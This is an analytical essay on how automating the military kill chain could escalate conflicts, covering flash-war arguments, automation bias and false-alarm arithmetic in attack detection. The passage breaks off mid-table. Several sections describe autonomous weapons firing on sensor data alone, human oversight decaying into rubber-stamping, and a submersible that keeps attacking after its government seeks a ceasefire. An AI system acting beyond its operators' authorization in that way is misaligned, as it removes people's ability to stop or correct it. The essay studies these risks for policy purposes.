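# Where automation in the military kill chain creates a risk of escalation

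## The six stages of a strike and the ways a conflict escalates

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force attacks a target, from first detecting it to checking the damage. The usual version has six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict across a threshold that at least one side considers important. Armed forces are putting software into the kill chain largely to save time, and people who study war disagree about the stage at which the added speed becomes dangerous. Some put the danger at the engage stage, where autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other faster than people can intervene, which they call a flash war. Others put it earlier, arguing that faster detection, faster judgments about who carried out an attack and faster proposals of targets can escalate a conflict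 even when a person approves every strike.

### A procedure for targets that move

The sequence addresses the problem of hitting targets that move. In the 1991 Gulf War, US aircraft destroyed fixed targets with new precision weapons but could not catch Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, trucks that fired a ballistic missile and drove away. Finding a launcher took longer than its crew needed to "shoot and scoot", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 the first four steps, from finding to targeting, would be feasible against "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". His prediction became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were later added to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess*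 (2000).

NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo set a benchmark for the speed of a strike. A U-2 reconnaissance plane could change course to look at a new spot. Its images went to an air base in California for analysis and then to an operations center in Vicenza, Italy, where officers decided whether to strike and passed the data to aircraft already circling nearby. The process took 12 minutes at its fastest. In February 2000 General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, set a goal of "single-digit minutes" from the order to scan to the bomb on the target, which sounded extravagant. *It's About Time* (Benitez 2017) records an old saying that a strike in under an hour took skill, one in under half an hour took skill and luck, and for one in under ten minutes you "gotta be crazy".

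Benitez, an Air Force weapons officer, also gives the timeline of a strike from the Iraq war. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a crater. Information and approval took about 48 minutes, and the flight and bombing took about 12. Saddam Hussein survived, and US soldiers captured him that December.

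Automation can shorten some of the delays in a strike more easily than others. Software cuts the time it takes to pass information between people. After the Kosovo campaign, Major General Daniel Leaf flew on two similar training missions. British Harrier pilots working from spoken directions needed about ten minutes to spot their target, while F-16 pilots with a rudimentary data link needed less than one. Approval can take far longer. With more than a dozen countries voting on targets in the Kosovo campaign, clearing each one took an average of 14 days, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Software shortens approval only if commanders agree to approve faster or in advance. Leaf recommended clearing the targets and settling the rules before the aircraft take off. Aircraft also need time to reach the target. If one is 20 minutes away, Leaf said, no data link will produce a nine-minute kill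 chain.

### One launcher, six stages

Suppose two states are at war and one has parked a truck-mounted missile launcher at the edge of a wood. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) sets out what the other state's staff would do next. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* is a good guide to the software, as an official account from a country that is using such software in a large war.

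Finding means detecting possible targets, such as when a drone or satellite picks up a shape or a radio emission. Commanders have already decided where to look and which kinds of target matter, and under the doctrine they should not send sensors out without some idea of what they may collect. Software can then scan the images. The Ukrainian ministry credits its Avengers system with identifying 70% of enemy equipment in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month, and says that automatic analysis can save analysts up to 90% of their time on this task. The ministry gives no rate of false alarms, though a false alarm could put a civilian, such as the driver of a logging truck, at risk of attack.

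At the fix stage, the staff try to establish what the object is and exactly where it is. More sensors turn toward the wood, and software combines their data and compares the outline with known vehicles. The doctrine describes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent. A person decides whether the identification is good enough, and whether the truck justifies taking a sensor that another unit was counting on. An object that passes can become a target nomination, which is a proposal, not yet approved, to attack a person, object or place.

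When the truck drives off, the staff must track it, which means keeping unbroken contact. If the sensors lose it behind a ridge, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again. Video analysis software can follow a vehicle for hours, long after a human analyst would tire. People still choose which sensors stay on the truck and revise their estimate of how long it will remain exposed.

In the target stage, which can be the longest, staff work out how to hit the launcher and whether they are allowed to. They check the rules of engagement (orders on when and how a force may fight), the law of war and the list of places that no one may strike. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, match an aircraft and a weapon to the job, and obtain approval. Prioritization software can rank the launcher against other targets and suggest the weapon. In 2000, Jumper imagined a similar program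 that would bring a planner to "the 90th percentile of certainty" about the best plan and then ask whether to go ahead.

Engaging begins with another check that the target is hostile. Someone then gives the order, and the weapon's operator has to receive and understand it. The commander of the air forces can delegate the authority to give this order to a duty officer or an aircrew, but for certain sensitive targets the authority may rest with someone above the theater commander. Ukraine's ministry says that a human makes the final decision to engage and that the possible consequences of an error limit how much autonomy a system gets.

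In the last stage, assessment, a force learns whether the strike worked and decides whether to repeat it. A camera in the bomb's nose shows where the bomb was heading when the picture cut out, and a drone overhead may show the wreck, but assessment can also take weeks. Experts had to visit the sites in Kosovo to count the Serbian armor that NATO had destroyed, because the Serbs had put out decoys and might have dragged damaged hulks away. The Ukrainian ministry credits AI with speeding up finding, fixing, tracking and targeting, but names no particular contribution to assessment. If AI generally speeds up those stages more than assessment, forces will be able to strike faster than they can assess the results.

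The six stage names also don't show how much of the work comes before the shot. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (2023), Johnson, Green and colleagues split the sequence into 28 functions that software might support. Of these, 21 fall before the engage stage, including seven in fix alone. The count doesn't measure time or danger, but it shows how many functions could be automated without building an autonomous weapon. The researchers add that riskier functions often need a human user, so the tasks before the shot are in many cases also easier to hand over to software.

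### Loops, shortcuts and planned strikes

Real operations seldom follow the six stages in order. The doctrine describes the process as iterative, with staff sometimes carrying out steps in parallel. When an armed drone makes the first detection, find and fix can happen almost at once, and target and engage may follow without lengthy coordination. Benitez cites the Tomahawk Block IV cruise missile, in service since 2004, which accepts a new target in flight, so targeting can begin after launch. He also describes future weapons that a force would launch first and that would then find and fix targets on their own, either pausing for approval or striking under permission given before launch.

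The six stages also describe only what the US Air Force calls dynamic targeting, the procedure for targets identified too late to include in the planned missions. Targets known earlier go through a slower process, in which staff spend 72 to 96 hours building a daily schedule of missions, usually with about five schedules in progress at once. The Air Force stresses that the two procedures differ in timing and hardly at all in substance. It also warns against assuming that planned strikes are for buildings and dynamic ones for vehicles. For example, a launcher can be scheduled as a target if planners know where it is garaged, and a building that was on no target list can become an urgent target because a particular general has entered it.

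The time available to object to a strike matters for escalation. A lawyer, an intelligence analyst or a minister has days to object to a planned strike, but may have only minutes when the target is fleeting. The pressure to automate is greatest for strikes on such targets.

### Who fired?

Attribution, the judgment of who carried out an attack or hostile act, is not one of the six stages, although it draws on the same sensors. If the launcher fires first and its missile hits an air base, investigators can use records from the find and fix stages to trace the missile back to the wood. The doctrine describes this as running the process partly "in reverse", using stored data to follow a target back to its point of origin. US forces did this in Iraq and Afghanistan to locate base camps.

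That gives them a location, but it does not tell them whether the crew belonged to the enemy's army, to an ally or to a militia with borrowed equipment, or whether anyone had ordered the launch. The third level of identification, intent, helps only a little, because it concerns such things as whether a vehicle or aircraft is heading toward friendly forces. Whether a government meant to start or widen a war is a political judgment. Leaders use it to decide whether to respond and against whom, and operators work within that decision. If the leaders are mistaken, their forces can strike the wrong country even when every step of the kill chain works correctly.

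### Three ways to escalate

Writers generally divide escalation into three types, which are deliberate, inadvertent and accidental. The RAND Corporation's 2008 study *Dangerous Thresholds* applies this division to war in general, and *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), applies it to nuclear war. The launcher will serve as an example of all three types.

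In deliberate escalation, a government intensifies the conflict on purpose. For example, a government that is losing might order strikes on launchers deep inside enemy territory that it had previously spared. It may want to gain a military advantage or to show the enemy how much further it is prepared to go.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately does something that crosses the other's threshold without expecting it to. Russia's Iskander system, for instance, launches short-range missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A commander who destroys several launchers to stop a conventional bombardment may appear to the other side to have begun disarming its nuclear forces. The other side fears losing its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. SIPRI lists a conventional strike that unintentionally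 compromises a nuclear deterrent among the routes to nuclear use. A strike on the launchers would have this effect even if the recognition software correctly identified the vehicle and had the right coordinates and time.

Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorized act. For example, the bomb meant for the launcher hits the wrong target, or the aircraft carrying it strays into a country that was not in the war.

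*Dangerous Thresholds* proposes a different remedy for each kind of escalation. Deterrence works against deliberate escalation. To prevent accidents, a force needs training, clear rules of engagement and firm command. To avoid inadvertent escalation, it needs to learn where the enemy's thresholds lie and state its own, which is hard because thresholds are subjective and sometimes shift during a war. Better sensors and more accurate software should therefore reduce accidents but may do little about inadvertent escalation, because sensors can identify a weapon such as an Iskander, but not what its owner would consider intolerable. The study also observes that it is people who escalate, using weapons, but that any technology that gives a force more speed, range and lethality lets it cross thresholds faster.

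Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, and few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorization. This is a serious objection to worrying about escalation through automation, and it is strongest against scenarios in which machines or junior officers start a war by themselves. It is weaker against inadvertent escalation in the sense used here, where somebody authorizes an act but misjudges how the enemy will take it. It also concerns how wars begin, while much of the worry about automation concerns wars already under way. If anything, the historical record is a reason to focus on what leaders believe when they give their approval.

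### Civilian harm is a separate matter

Whether a strike kills civilians and whether it escalates the conflict are separate questions, but they are easy to conflate because public argument about AI in targeting is mostly about civilian deaths. A strike on a launcher in a village may kill a family, and may be a crime, while the enemy goes on fighting as before. A strike on an Iskander missile launcher in an empty forest may be lawful and precise and harm no civilians, yet bring a nuclear power close to using its nuclear weapons.

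The two concerns also overlap. *Dangerous Thresholds* lists deliberate attacks on civilians among the acts that an enemy will most obviously consider escalatory. US doctrine puts both concerns under the heading of "sensitive targets", which includes strikes whose expected harm to civilians exceeds a national limit and strikes that could have adverse political effects. Still, a count of civilian deaths from software-assisted targeting is not evidence about escalation unless one also knows what the other side did next and why.

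### Who or what decides

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the US Department of Defense's definition, which includes weapons that an operator can override. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) shows that the definition covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radars, and even landmines, many of them decades old. Lundgren and Wood consider it too broad for most purposes but a sound base for more detailed definitions. States have yet to agree on a legal definition. Against the launcher, an autonomous weapon might be a drone that its crew sends to circle over the wood, where it identifies the truck and dives on it without further human approval.

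A decision-support system is software that organizes data, makes predictions or recommends actions for a person who then decides what to do. It might flag the truck, rank it above forty other vehicles and propose bombing it. It could use the same recognition program that guides the drone. The two systems differ in whether a person decides to strike after the program produces its output.

That decision is human authorization, a person's approval of a particular strike before anyone carries it out. An officer who switches on an autonomous weapon over a stretch of forest has approved a search and whatever it turns up, but has not authorized any particular strike. The power to override a strike is not authorization either, because a supervisor who notices nothing, or notices too late, lets the strike happen without approving it.

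Even when a strike requires human authorization, an officer may approve it with too little thought because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny. Someone with a confident recommendation and two minutes to decide has little means of checking it. SIPRI lists automation bias, false outputs from AI systems and the loss of skill among operators as factors that could lead a force to misidentify a threat. It also warns that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may make a decision-maker more likely to act.

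Both routes leave people less time to think. At the engage stage, the lost time may be only the seconds between a machine's detection and its shot, but those seconds are a person's last chance to stop the shot. Earlier in the chain, it is the minutes or hours in which an analyst might have recognized a decoy, an adviser might have pointed out that the launcher could carry a nuclear warhead, or a government might have learned that somebody else had fired. The argument about autonomous weapons and the argument about faster detection and attribution differ over the stage at which lost time matters most.

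## Theory: autonomous weapons reacting to each other

The worry at the engage stage is that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could keep returning each other's fire, and that the exchange could grow before anyone on either side has worked out how it began. Nobody has observed such a "flash war", so the case for expecting one rests on reasoning about how the weapons would behave and on comparisons with civilian software that has already run out of control.

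*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) sets out the argument in detail and ends with a call for a ban. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, came to a similar worry from inside the defense establishment. He published *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* in 2016 and warned of a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018).

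### From a false sign to a counter-attack

Altmann and Sauer focus mainly on swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each following its own pilot. The US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones in October 2016. Altmann and Sauer describe a scenario in which two states in a severe political crisis both think war may break out, and their swarms are operating close together.

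At such short range there is no time to consult a person. Communication adds a delay of up to a few seconds, the person then needs perhaps a few minutes to think, and a side that waits that long could lose its drones. Engineers therefore have to write software beforehand that makes the drones evade or shoot back if their sensors pick up signs of an attack. Shooting back is appealing because a swarm that hesitates may never get to use its weapons.

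Then the first swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or an opposing drone swerves unexpectedly, or a component fails. The first swarm counter-attacks, although nobody has attacked it. The second swarm's sensors detect a real attack, and it counter-attacks under its own rule. After the first mistaken shot, both systems are working as designed, so better recognition software would not stop the exchange.

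The first shot in this scenario is accidental escalation. The later shots are closer to inadvertent escalation, because people on both sides deliberately approved a response rule without foreseeing where it would lead.

Testing might not reveal how two swarms would react to each other, because each side can test its own swarm but can't rehearse against the other's real software. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) argues that experience won't remove the uncertainty either. A more adaptable enemy can exploit a perfectly predictable weapon, so designers have a reason to avoid predictability, and lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to their successors. A commander may not even know under what conditions his own side's weapons would fire first.

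Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. Missile flight times of 10 to 30 minutes gave people time to check those warnings again, but two swarms at close range leave no time for that.

### Two pricing programs and a stock-market crash

In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon. Two booksellers were each using a program to set prices, and the programs reacted to each other, raising the price for weeks until one of the sellers stepped in. Altmann and Sauer use the episode to show that programs can interact to produce a result that neither owner wanted. It also shows that slowness alone doesn't prevent such results, since the sellers had weeks to notice the rising price, far longer than any officer would have.

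The stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 was much faster. An infantry officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader (Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton) describe it in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. It began with a large sale of futures contracts on the S&P 500 index. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded back and forth and amplified the decline. Human investors saw prices falling and sold too, which pushed them down further. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 9%, much of it within minutes, and about $1 trillion in market value disappeared. Selling early in a falling market is a sensible way for one trader to limit a loss, but when everyone does it the market falls further. Brown, Gould and Hamilton add that the definitive cause of the crash has still not been established.

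Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too far too fast. Altmann and Sauer credit them with keeping the 2010 crash from spreading, while the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay treats it as evidence that breakers tied to a whole index were too coarse, which led exchanges to add breakers for individual stocks. Whichever account is right, someone had the authority to halt all trading and could improve the rule afterwards.

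The comparison with war fails here because no authority above states can halt both armies at once. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that there is no good way to build circuit breakers into warfare and no way to "call timeout". The market episodes are still evidence that runaway loops happen, and the lack of such an authority is a reason to think a military loop would be harder to stop.

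Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose creating a circuit breaker by treaty. States would agree on a measure of escalation that combined, for example, the number of combatants, the spread of the fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. They acknowledge that an aggressor might get what it wanted without tripping the breaker, but answer that the measure could take account of subtler aggression and that a short-term tactical defeat is better than a wider war. Such a defeat would be hard for the losing government to accept. Verification would also be hard. In discussing a ban, Altmann and Sauer point out that a state could change its software back within minutes of an inspection.

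A state could take a more modest step without a treaty. A Belfer Center paper describes automated warning systems that can pause engagements when they detect risk factors, but such a system pauses only the weapons of the state that installed it.

### A response rule in numbers

In an illustration with invented numbers, two sides take turns, and each answers the other's last move at 1.2 times its strength. If the first move has a strength of 1, the *n*th answer has a strength of 1.2 to the power *n*. The strength passes 100 at the 26th answer, which comes after 26 seconds at one move a second, or 26 hours at one move an hour.

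If each side responds at 0.8 times the strength of the last move, the strength falls to about 0.3% of its starting level after 26 responses. By then the fighting has effectively died away, and faster weapons would only make that happen sooner.

The response rule determines whether the exchange escalates or dies down, and speed determines how long people have to change its course. In 26 hours, a government can telephone the other side, find out about the glint and order a weaker response, but in 26 seconds an officer might only have time to read the alert.

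The two sides' multipliers can differ, and the exchange escalates if their product is greater than 1, even if one side shows restraint. If a cautious state responds with 0.9 times the force used against it and its opponent responds with 1.3 times, the exchange grows by 17% each time both sides have responded.

Slowing down one side helps more, at least in theory. If one state's weapons answer within a second but the other state requires an officer to spend ten minutes approving each answer, the hundredfold growth takes a little over two hours, because 13 of the 26 answers belong to the slower state. A state could adopt that safeguard without anyone else's consent. But the weapons in this example take turns. A real swarm might keep shooting, and after ten minutes the slower state might have nothing left to answer with. This risk pushes both states toward letting their weapons answer within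 a second.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario with the same structure. Governments hard-code "red lines" into drone fleets, one violation triggers an automated response that crosses a more serious line, and the cascade ends in a world war. The scenario assumes that each response is stronger than the last, but a government can choose how strong its response will be when it writes the rule.

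### What a flash war requires

Autonomous weapons can escalate a conflict by reacting to each other only if four conditions hold at once. The first is that both sides have such weapons. Altmann and Sauer concede that their escalatory mechanism would not operate in asymmetric conflicts, where the adversary has none. If an autonomous drone searching a wood for a missile truck hits the wrong truck in such a conflict, the enemy may retaliate the next day, but it has no autonomous weapon to fire back within a second. Altmann and Sauer's argument therefore does not apply to many wars, including most campaigns by a strong state against a poorly equipped one.

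It does not refute another argument in their article, that swarms would tempt states to attack on purpose because they put no soldiers at risk, can be cheap and are hard to defend against. Such an attack would be deliberate escalation, and it could happen even if the victim owned no drones.

The weapons must also be in contact, meaning that each side can detect and hit the other's weapons. In the interview, Scharre named the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait as places where US and Chinese drones might come that close in peacetime.

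Third, the weapons must have permission to fire based on their sensor data alone. The loop never starts if a swarm is allowed to evade but not shoot, or if a person has to authorize each strike and considers each one carefully.

Finally, the clash has to matter politically to count as escalation. If two swarms destroy each other over an empty stretch of sea and neither government cares, the conflict has not escalated. Altmann and Sauer are most worried about swarms that could attack nuclear delivery systems, command posts or antennas. The possibility of such an attack would make a nuclear-armed opponent more nervous, even if the swarm's owner had little faith that it would work.

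The argument holds only when all four conditions are met, so it applies to a fairly narrow set of situations, in which two advanced states have forces in a contested area ready to fire at very short notice. These are also the situations in which a mistake would do the most damage.

### Would commanders give up control?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that armed forces would put themselves in this position, because leaders dislike limiting their own options in a conflict and militaries want weapons that work and that they fully control. He writes that some predictions of AI-driven escalation require states to act against the obvious logic of military behavior. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from a US research organization, raised the related objection that common fears about autonomy ignore the larger process of which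 any weapon is a part. CNA rated the risk behind these fears as low, but it was assessing civilian casualties and friendly fire, so its rating is weak evidence about escalation. Altmann and Sauer themselves note that commanders have a good reason to keep people involved when weapons can shoot at their own side faster than anyone can intervene.

Scharre suggests another reason for wanting people there. A soldier told to use force in self-defense but not to start a war will make some sense of the order, but Scharre is not confident that software would. In the terms of the illustration, a sensible officer can respond at 1.2 times in one place and at 0.8 times in another, depending on what seems to be happening.

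Those who fear a flash war reply that competition may override these preferences. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, and would delegate authority only in areas faster than human reactions, such as cyber and electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Scharre calls this an arms race in speed, in which neither side wants to hand over the decision but each fears being slower. Air and missile defense systems are a partial precedent. They have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles leave crews too little time to respond. But these systems mostly shoot at missiles, and a government can tolerate a mistaken shot at a missile far more easily than a mistaken attack on a foreign fleet.

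Commanders could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Scharre argued in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that people who hand more and more tasks to machines, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, will be unable to supervise them all and will have to trust the system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group ARI, makes the same point about "human on the loop" supervision, in which a person can override a weapon but doesn't have to approve each shot. It argues that the difference in speed between people and machines turns this supervision into rubber-stamping.

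Horowitz's objection is strong for nuclear weapons, his main subject, because no government wants to fire them by mistake. It is weaker for cheap drones, because a commander may tolerate the occasional misfire and give them permissions that he would never give a missile crew. Horowitz also expects users to trust a new technology more than they should at first. He says that no empirical evidence yet exists to settle the dispute, and wargames, such as RAND's wargame on "thinking machines", are an imperfect substitute.

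### Distance and ammunition

No real force could sustain the unlimited growth in the illustration. If the first move consists of ten drones, the two sides will have used about 6,800 between them by the time the exchange has grown a hundredfold. Few commanders would have that many in one place, so the fighting would probably stop when the launchers were empty.

Distance also slows these exchanges. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers 28 meters in a second and needs 12 minutes to travel 20 kilometers. An exchange at one move a second is possible between weapons already close together, or in fields such as jamming and hacking, where nothing has to fly. Elsewhere, people would have at least a few minutes to intervene.

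Scharre largely accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missile salvos would still take hours and that even a lightning ground invasion would take at least days, because AI does little to change how fast physical objects move. He thinks "hyperwar", large-scale fighting too fast for people to manage, is perhaps 30 or 40 years away. He expects attackers and defenders to cede control to machines much sooner in cyberspace, where Russian attacks have brought down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) warns that exaggerated forecasts have too much influence on the debate about military AI, and some talk of wars that begin and end in seconds deserves that criticism.

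Still, a clash can escalate without growing large. A small drone carries at most a few hundred grams of explosive, but Altmann and Sauer note that this is enough to kill a political leader or damage a sensor. Ten drones that disable an early-warning radar may cross a threshold that a thousand drones over open water would not. The physical limits make it unlikely that machines could fight a whole war before anyone noticed, but they are much less of an obstacle to a minute or two of violence, after which two governments have to decide how to respond.

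### From a clash to a wider war

After an incident between drones, somebody would still have to widen the war. Scharre concedes that the historical record counts against the argument at this step. He doesn't think such an incident would lead to full-scale war by itself, unless leaders were looking for an excuse.

Leys suggests that automation might also help leaders back down in a crisis. He imagines a Russian air-defense system shooting down a Turkish jet, after which Moscow blames a malfunction. Nobody can verify the claim, but it gives the United States, Turkey's ally, a way to avoid a military response. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," he writes. He also points out that destroyed drones have no grieving families. Iran's detention of ten US sailors in January 2016 caused a public outcry, while China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone that December drew a muted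 reaction. But governments may send unmanned patrols where they would not have risked a pilot. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous.

A paper in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, describes two relevant drone incidents. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down. Israel then bombed the base it had come from, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defenses and military positions before Russia stepped in and the exchange ended. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike, canceled it less than an hour before it was due and approved cyberattacks instead. The paper treats these cases as proof that drones encourage recklessness. They do show that the loss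 of an unmanned aircraft isn't always trivial, but people made each major decision, and in 2019 Trump had time to reverse his.

Autonomous weapons could take away some of that room. In another of Leys's scenarios, a US drone fires first on a Chinese air-defense system, and the clash destroys both machines and the records that might have explained it. Each government accuses the other. The United States has also sent out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships, and it loses the satellites it needs to recall them. Two weeks later, during a ceasefire, one of the submersibles sinks a cruiser and the talks collapse. The submersible is dangerous because it keeps fighting after the United States wants to stop, and it would be just as dangerous if it were slow.

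Scharre replies that if a group of foreign drones strikes something, the government of the country attacked may be unable to tell whether anyone intended it, and an angry public may demand revenge before the answer is known. A claim of malfunction, which Leys presents as a way to de-escalate, works only if the other side is willing to believe it.

Of the three objections, this gap between a clash and a war seems the most damaging to the flash-war argument in its pure form. Machines could start the shooting and intensify it within a battle, but leaders would normally have to order any expansion of the conflict much beyond the forces in contact, based on what they believed had happened.

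### The argument in 2025 and 2026

More recently, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also compares a feedback loop between opposing AI systems to a stock-market flash crash. It warns that violence could escalate before people can intervene, with especially severe results if the systems are connected to nuclear arsenals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds an earlier cause, a race to build advanced AI, which would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

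In the largest change to the argument, some proponents now apply it to decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine software that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and offers a commander several responses. With only minutes to act, the commander is prone to automation bias, and human involvement would then delay escalation without preventing it. Opposing systems still react to each other in this scenario, but through a person's approval, and the speed of the exchange depends on how quickly the software can detect an attack and propose a response.

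In 2017 Altmann and Sauer wrote that autonomous weapons, which they defined fairly strictly, were not yet operational. But Vision of Humanity reported in 2026 that Russia had fielded munitions that identify targets without a human operator. A flash war would also need an opponent with similar weapons and permissions, close enough to shoot back.

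## Theory: faster detection and attribution

A conflict can also escalate through the find and fix stages, even between states that own no autonomous weapons. Suppose one state's software detects a column of enemy missile trucks leaving their garages at night and rates an attack as likely. A general reads the warning, thinks for a few minutes, disperses the bombers and puts the air defenses on alert. The enemy's software detects the bombers moving, and a general on that side approves a matching step. The trucks were only leaving for an exercise, but by morning each side is worried by the other's real preparations. A person approves every measure, but nobody has much time to find out why the trucks left.

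Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer make this argument in SIPRI's 2025 paper on nuclear escalation, which examines uses of AI outside nuclear weapons themselves. In their view, decision-support systems add to the risk mainly by undermining the conditions people need to exercise judgment, and much less by removing people from the process. An officer judging a warning needs time and some independent information to check it against. Software can take away both before anyone asks for permission to strike, so a rule requiring human authorization of each strike comes too late to restore them.

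### Describing, predicting and recommending

Chernavskikh and Palayer see a distinct risk in each function of a decision-support system, starting with describing a situation. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. According to Palantir, the system can also notify operators when the data meet conditions they have set.

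Even if such a display recommends nothing, somebody has chosen what it shows. A red symbol marked "launcher" may look the same whether the program assigned 60% or 95% confidence to the identification. SIPRI warns that layout and wording alone can lead a decision-maker to an escalatory conclusion. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

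Predictive systems do well when physics determines the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but may fail when they have to infer thoughts and intentions from actions. The danger is that an officer can receive both kinds of forecast as numbers on the same screen, where a 70% chance of attack within two days looks as reliable as a predicted impact point.

Bad predictions can also make leaders complacent. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) recalls that the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days during the missile crisis of 1962. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former inspector general of the US National Security Agency, thinks a system trained only on past events would tend to make the same mistake.

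Automation bias matters most in prescriptive systems, which recommend a course of action. Explaining the software's reasoning may not correct the bias. SIPRI points out that people who fully understand a system's logic may still be unable to assess its output, because time is short or the data are too complex. A recommendation also influences which options people discuss. If the software offers four military responses, tired staff with ten minutes to decide may compare those four and never discuss waiting.

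These arguments are about what could happen, and SIPRI presents most of them as possibilities. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, gives a reason to doubt some of them, which is that political leaders are confident in themselves and would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. Officers may also trust software too little, a problem that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call algorithm aversion. Singer's argument is convincing for a president who reads a recommendation to launch, but less so for the intelligence behind the recommendation, which a president can seldom check against the sensor data.

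### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software examines 100,000 observations, such as satellite images of bases and reports of troop movements, and that exactly one of them shows real preparations for an attack. The detector catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will almost certainly flag the real one, but it will also flag about 100 of the 99,999 harmless ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

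0.99 / (0.99 + 99.999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

An officer who hears that the detector "catches 99% of attacks" could easily mistake that figure for the chance that an alarm is right. Checking the alarms would correct the mistake, but checking all of the roughly 100 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) generalizes this result with a mathematical model of a government that sees imperfect signs of an attack and has to decide whether to retaliate. If detecting an attack and identifying the attacker are separate processes, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate affect the government's belief only through their ratio. In the example the ratio is 990 to 1. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely changes it, while cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold raises the chance that an alarm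 is real to about 9%. Faster software can make alarms less reliable if it lets the staff examine ten times as many observations and these still include only one real case, because they then get about 1,000 false alarms.

Real preparations are more common in a crisis. If 100 of the 100,000 observations were real, an alarm would be right about half the time, and officers would have good reason to take it more seriously. But harmless activity also looks more suspicious in a crisis, because forces disperse, call up reserves and talk more on the radio. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models that search computer records for intrusions. The models flagged a lot of harmless activity and seemed to react to unusual names and high volumes of activity. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold in the crisis, an alarm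 would again be right only about 9% of the time.

Adding a second detector of the same quality makes alarms much more reliable if the two detectors make mistakes for unrelated reasons. The second would repeat only 0.1% of the first one's 100 false alarms, or about 0.1 of an alarm on average, while both would catch the real case 98% of the time. An alarm from both would then be right about 91% of the time. The gain shrinks quickly if the second detector tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

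| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms remaining | Chance that an alarm from both is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 | 50% |
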